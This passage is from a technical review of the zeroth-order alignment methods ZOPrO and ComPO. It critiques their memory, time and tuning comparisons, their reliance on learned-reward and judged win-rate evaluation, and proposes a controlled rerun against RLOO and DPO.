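ZOPrO's peak memory was 35% lower than RLOO's. With adapters, gradients and optimiser state take only about 0.6 GB, so most of the 6.5 GB gap probably comes from activations and logits. Activation checkpointing and splitting batches into smaller pieces would reduce both. The training details mention adapters and split batches but not checkpointing, so the RLOO run may not be a strong baseline for memory. ZOPrO could also lower its own peak by splitting its batches. PPO's peak was slightly below RLOO's despite its critic, which also suggests that these figures depend on settings as well as on the algorithms.

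Tuning favoured ZOPrO, because Galatolo and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and shift size for it and kept the one that improved reward most, while PPO and RLOO used one fixed learning rate. PPO may well have needed different settings, since it easily collapsed into producing only the end-of-response marker in early tests and its reward fell in the final conversation run. If ZOPrO's nine trials were full conversation iterations, the search took 12 hours, longer than two RLOO runs.

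The evaluation uses only the learned reward, and a translation example shows why this is a weakness. The English sentence describes a man who turned informant against Massino while another man was testifying against him. ZOPrO's German version leaves out Massino and uses a verb that means "tested" instead of "testified". It still received a reward of 2.67, slightly more than the other translation in the paper, so a gain of 0.15 on this scale may not mean better translations.

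Galatolo and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They describe their evaluation as lightweight and call for people or automatic judges to compare the methods' outputs directly. They also note that they tested only one small model, that ZOPrO's steps are noisier than RLOO's, and that ZOPrO is overly sensitive to its settings. Poor settings sometimes made the policy degenerate.

Zeroth-order updates raised a learned reward on three text-generation tasks, whereas earlier work on such methods had focused on classification and question answering. As implemented, ZOPrO also used less time and memory per iteration than PPO and RLOO. The results don't establish whether it would beat a well-tuned RLOO run of the same length.

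### What ComPO adds

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, from September 2026, reports judged win rates, which the ZOPrO study lacks. Its method, ComPO, usually starts from a model already trained with DPO. It then trains on 100 stored pairs whose two responses had similar likelihoods under the reference model.

For each pair, ComPO tries at least 1,600 random shifts of the output layer. A shift succeeds if it makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. ComPO adds up the successful shifts, subtracts the others, and discards small entries, which leaves about 1% of the layer to update. If too few shifts succeed, it skips the pair.

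The main results compare ComPO with DPO on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and adjusts win rates for response length. ComPO led by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points on four models. *ComPO* (2025), the conference version, gives the same scores but describes them as the best of five trials. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, ComPO's best trial led DPO by 2.0 points, but its average trial led by only 0.9. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the same model's win rate was lower with ComPO (10.5%) than with DPO (14.4%), possibly because its responses were shorter with ComPO.

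More shifts improved the average but took longer. The paper reports that 600 shifts took 50 seconds on 30 A40 GPUs. If time grows in proportion to the number of shifts, 100 iterations on the Mistral model would take:

| Shifts per iteration | Average win rate | Lead over DPO | Estimated GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 24.7% | 0.6 points | 56 |
| 1,600 | 25.0% | 0.9 | 111 |
| 3,300 | 25.9% | 1.8 | 229 |
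| 5,400 | 26.5% | 2.4 | 375 |

Win rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0 points. The DPO baseline received none of this extra time, so the table doesn't show that ComPO is a better use of that time than further DPO training.

A newer version of ComPO also generates responses to measure how far the policy has drifted, and shortens its steps accordingly. It scored 1.3 to 4.3 points higher than DPO on three smaller models, but generating the responses takes extra time.

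The memory comparison is much less informative. ComPO needed about 23 GB per GPU for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against 77 GB for DPO and 69 GB for SimPO, but the paper cautions that these measurements come from different hardware and are not a controlled comparison. The same two baseline figures appear in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025), for runs on eight H100 GPUs, and match *SimPO* (2024), which reports that SimPO used about 10% less memory than DPO on that hardware. Anyone who has to run DPO before ComPO still needs enough memory for DPO, so the lower figure is useful mainly to someone who starts from a model that is already aligned.

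Most of the memory saving probably comes from training only the output layer. ComPO's peak for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was 16.3 GB. The model's weights take about 14.5 GB, and training its output layer with backpropagation and Adam would add about 1.8 GB, plus a little for logits. A first-order method restricted to the same layer would need about as much memory as ComPO and would get an exact gradient without trying thousands of shifts. Running DPO on that layer with the same 100 pairs would be a much fairer baseline.

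### A rerun that would decide the question

The main unanswered question is whether ZOPrO or RLOO gains more reward in the same time on the conversation task. A rerun could settle it as follows:

- Train Llama 3.2 1B with ZOPrO, RLOO and online DPO, using the same adapters, starting policy, frozen reward model and response limit.
- Use the same four GPUs and the same inference engine for every method, with the fastest batch arrangement that fits for each. Repeat the test with memory capped at 16 GB and checkpointing available to the first-order methods.
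- Set budgets of 80 and 300 minutes, with learning rates that reach zero at the end of each. If ZOPrO needs an earlier iteration to supply its first direction, count that time too.
- Give each method nine tuning trials per budget, then train the chosen settings with six new seeds, paired across methods.
- Store the adapter weights in 32-bit precision. ZOPrO's chosen setting makes each shift a hundred-thousandth as long as the previous policy change, and the 16-bit format used in the study could round such small shifts away.
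- Save a checkpoint every ten minutes and score it on 500 held-out prompts with the training reward model, a second reward model and a judge that compares responses with a fixed set.

The main comparison should be ZOPrO against RLOO on held-out reward after 80 minutes. If RLOO's original curve was a straight line, ZOPrO led by about 0.12 at that point. With six pairs and a standard deviation of 0.05 in their differences, the 95% interval would be about ±0.05, narrow enough to detect such a lead. The judge's win rates should then confirm that the extra reward reflects better responses.

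If RLOO wins at 80 minutes, the only reason left to use ZOPrO would be that the GPU is too small for RLOO, which the 16 GB test would check. If ZOPrO wins at 80 minutes but loses at 300, it would suit short runs.

Without the memory-capped runs, the 80-minute comparison needs 27 tuning runs and 18 final ones, or 240 GPU-hours. The 300-minute comparison would take another 900, so it makes sense to run the shorter one first.
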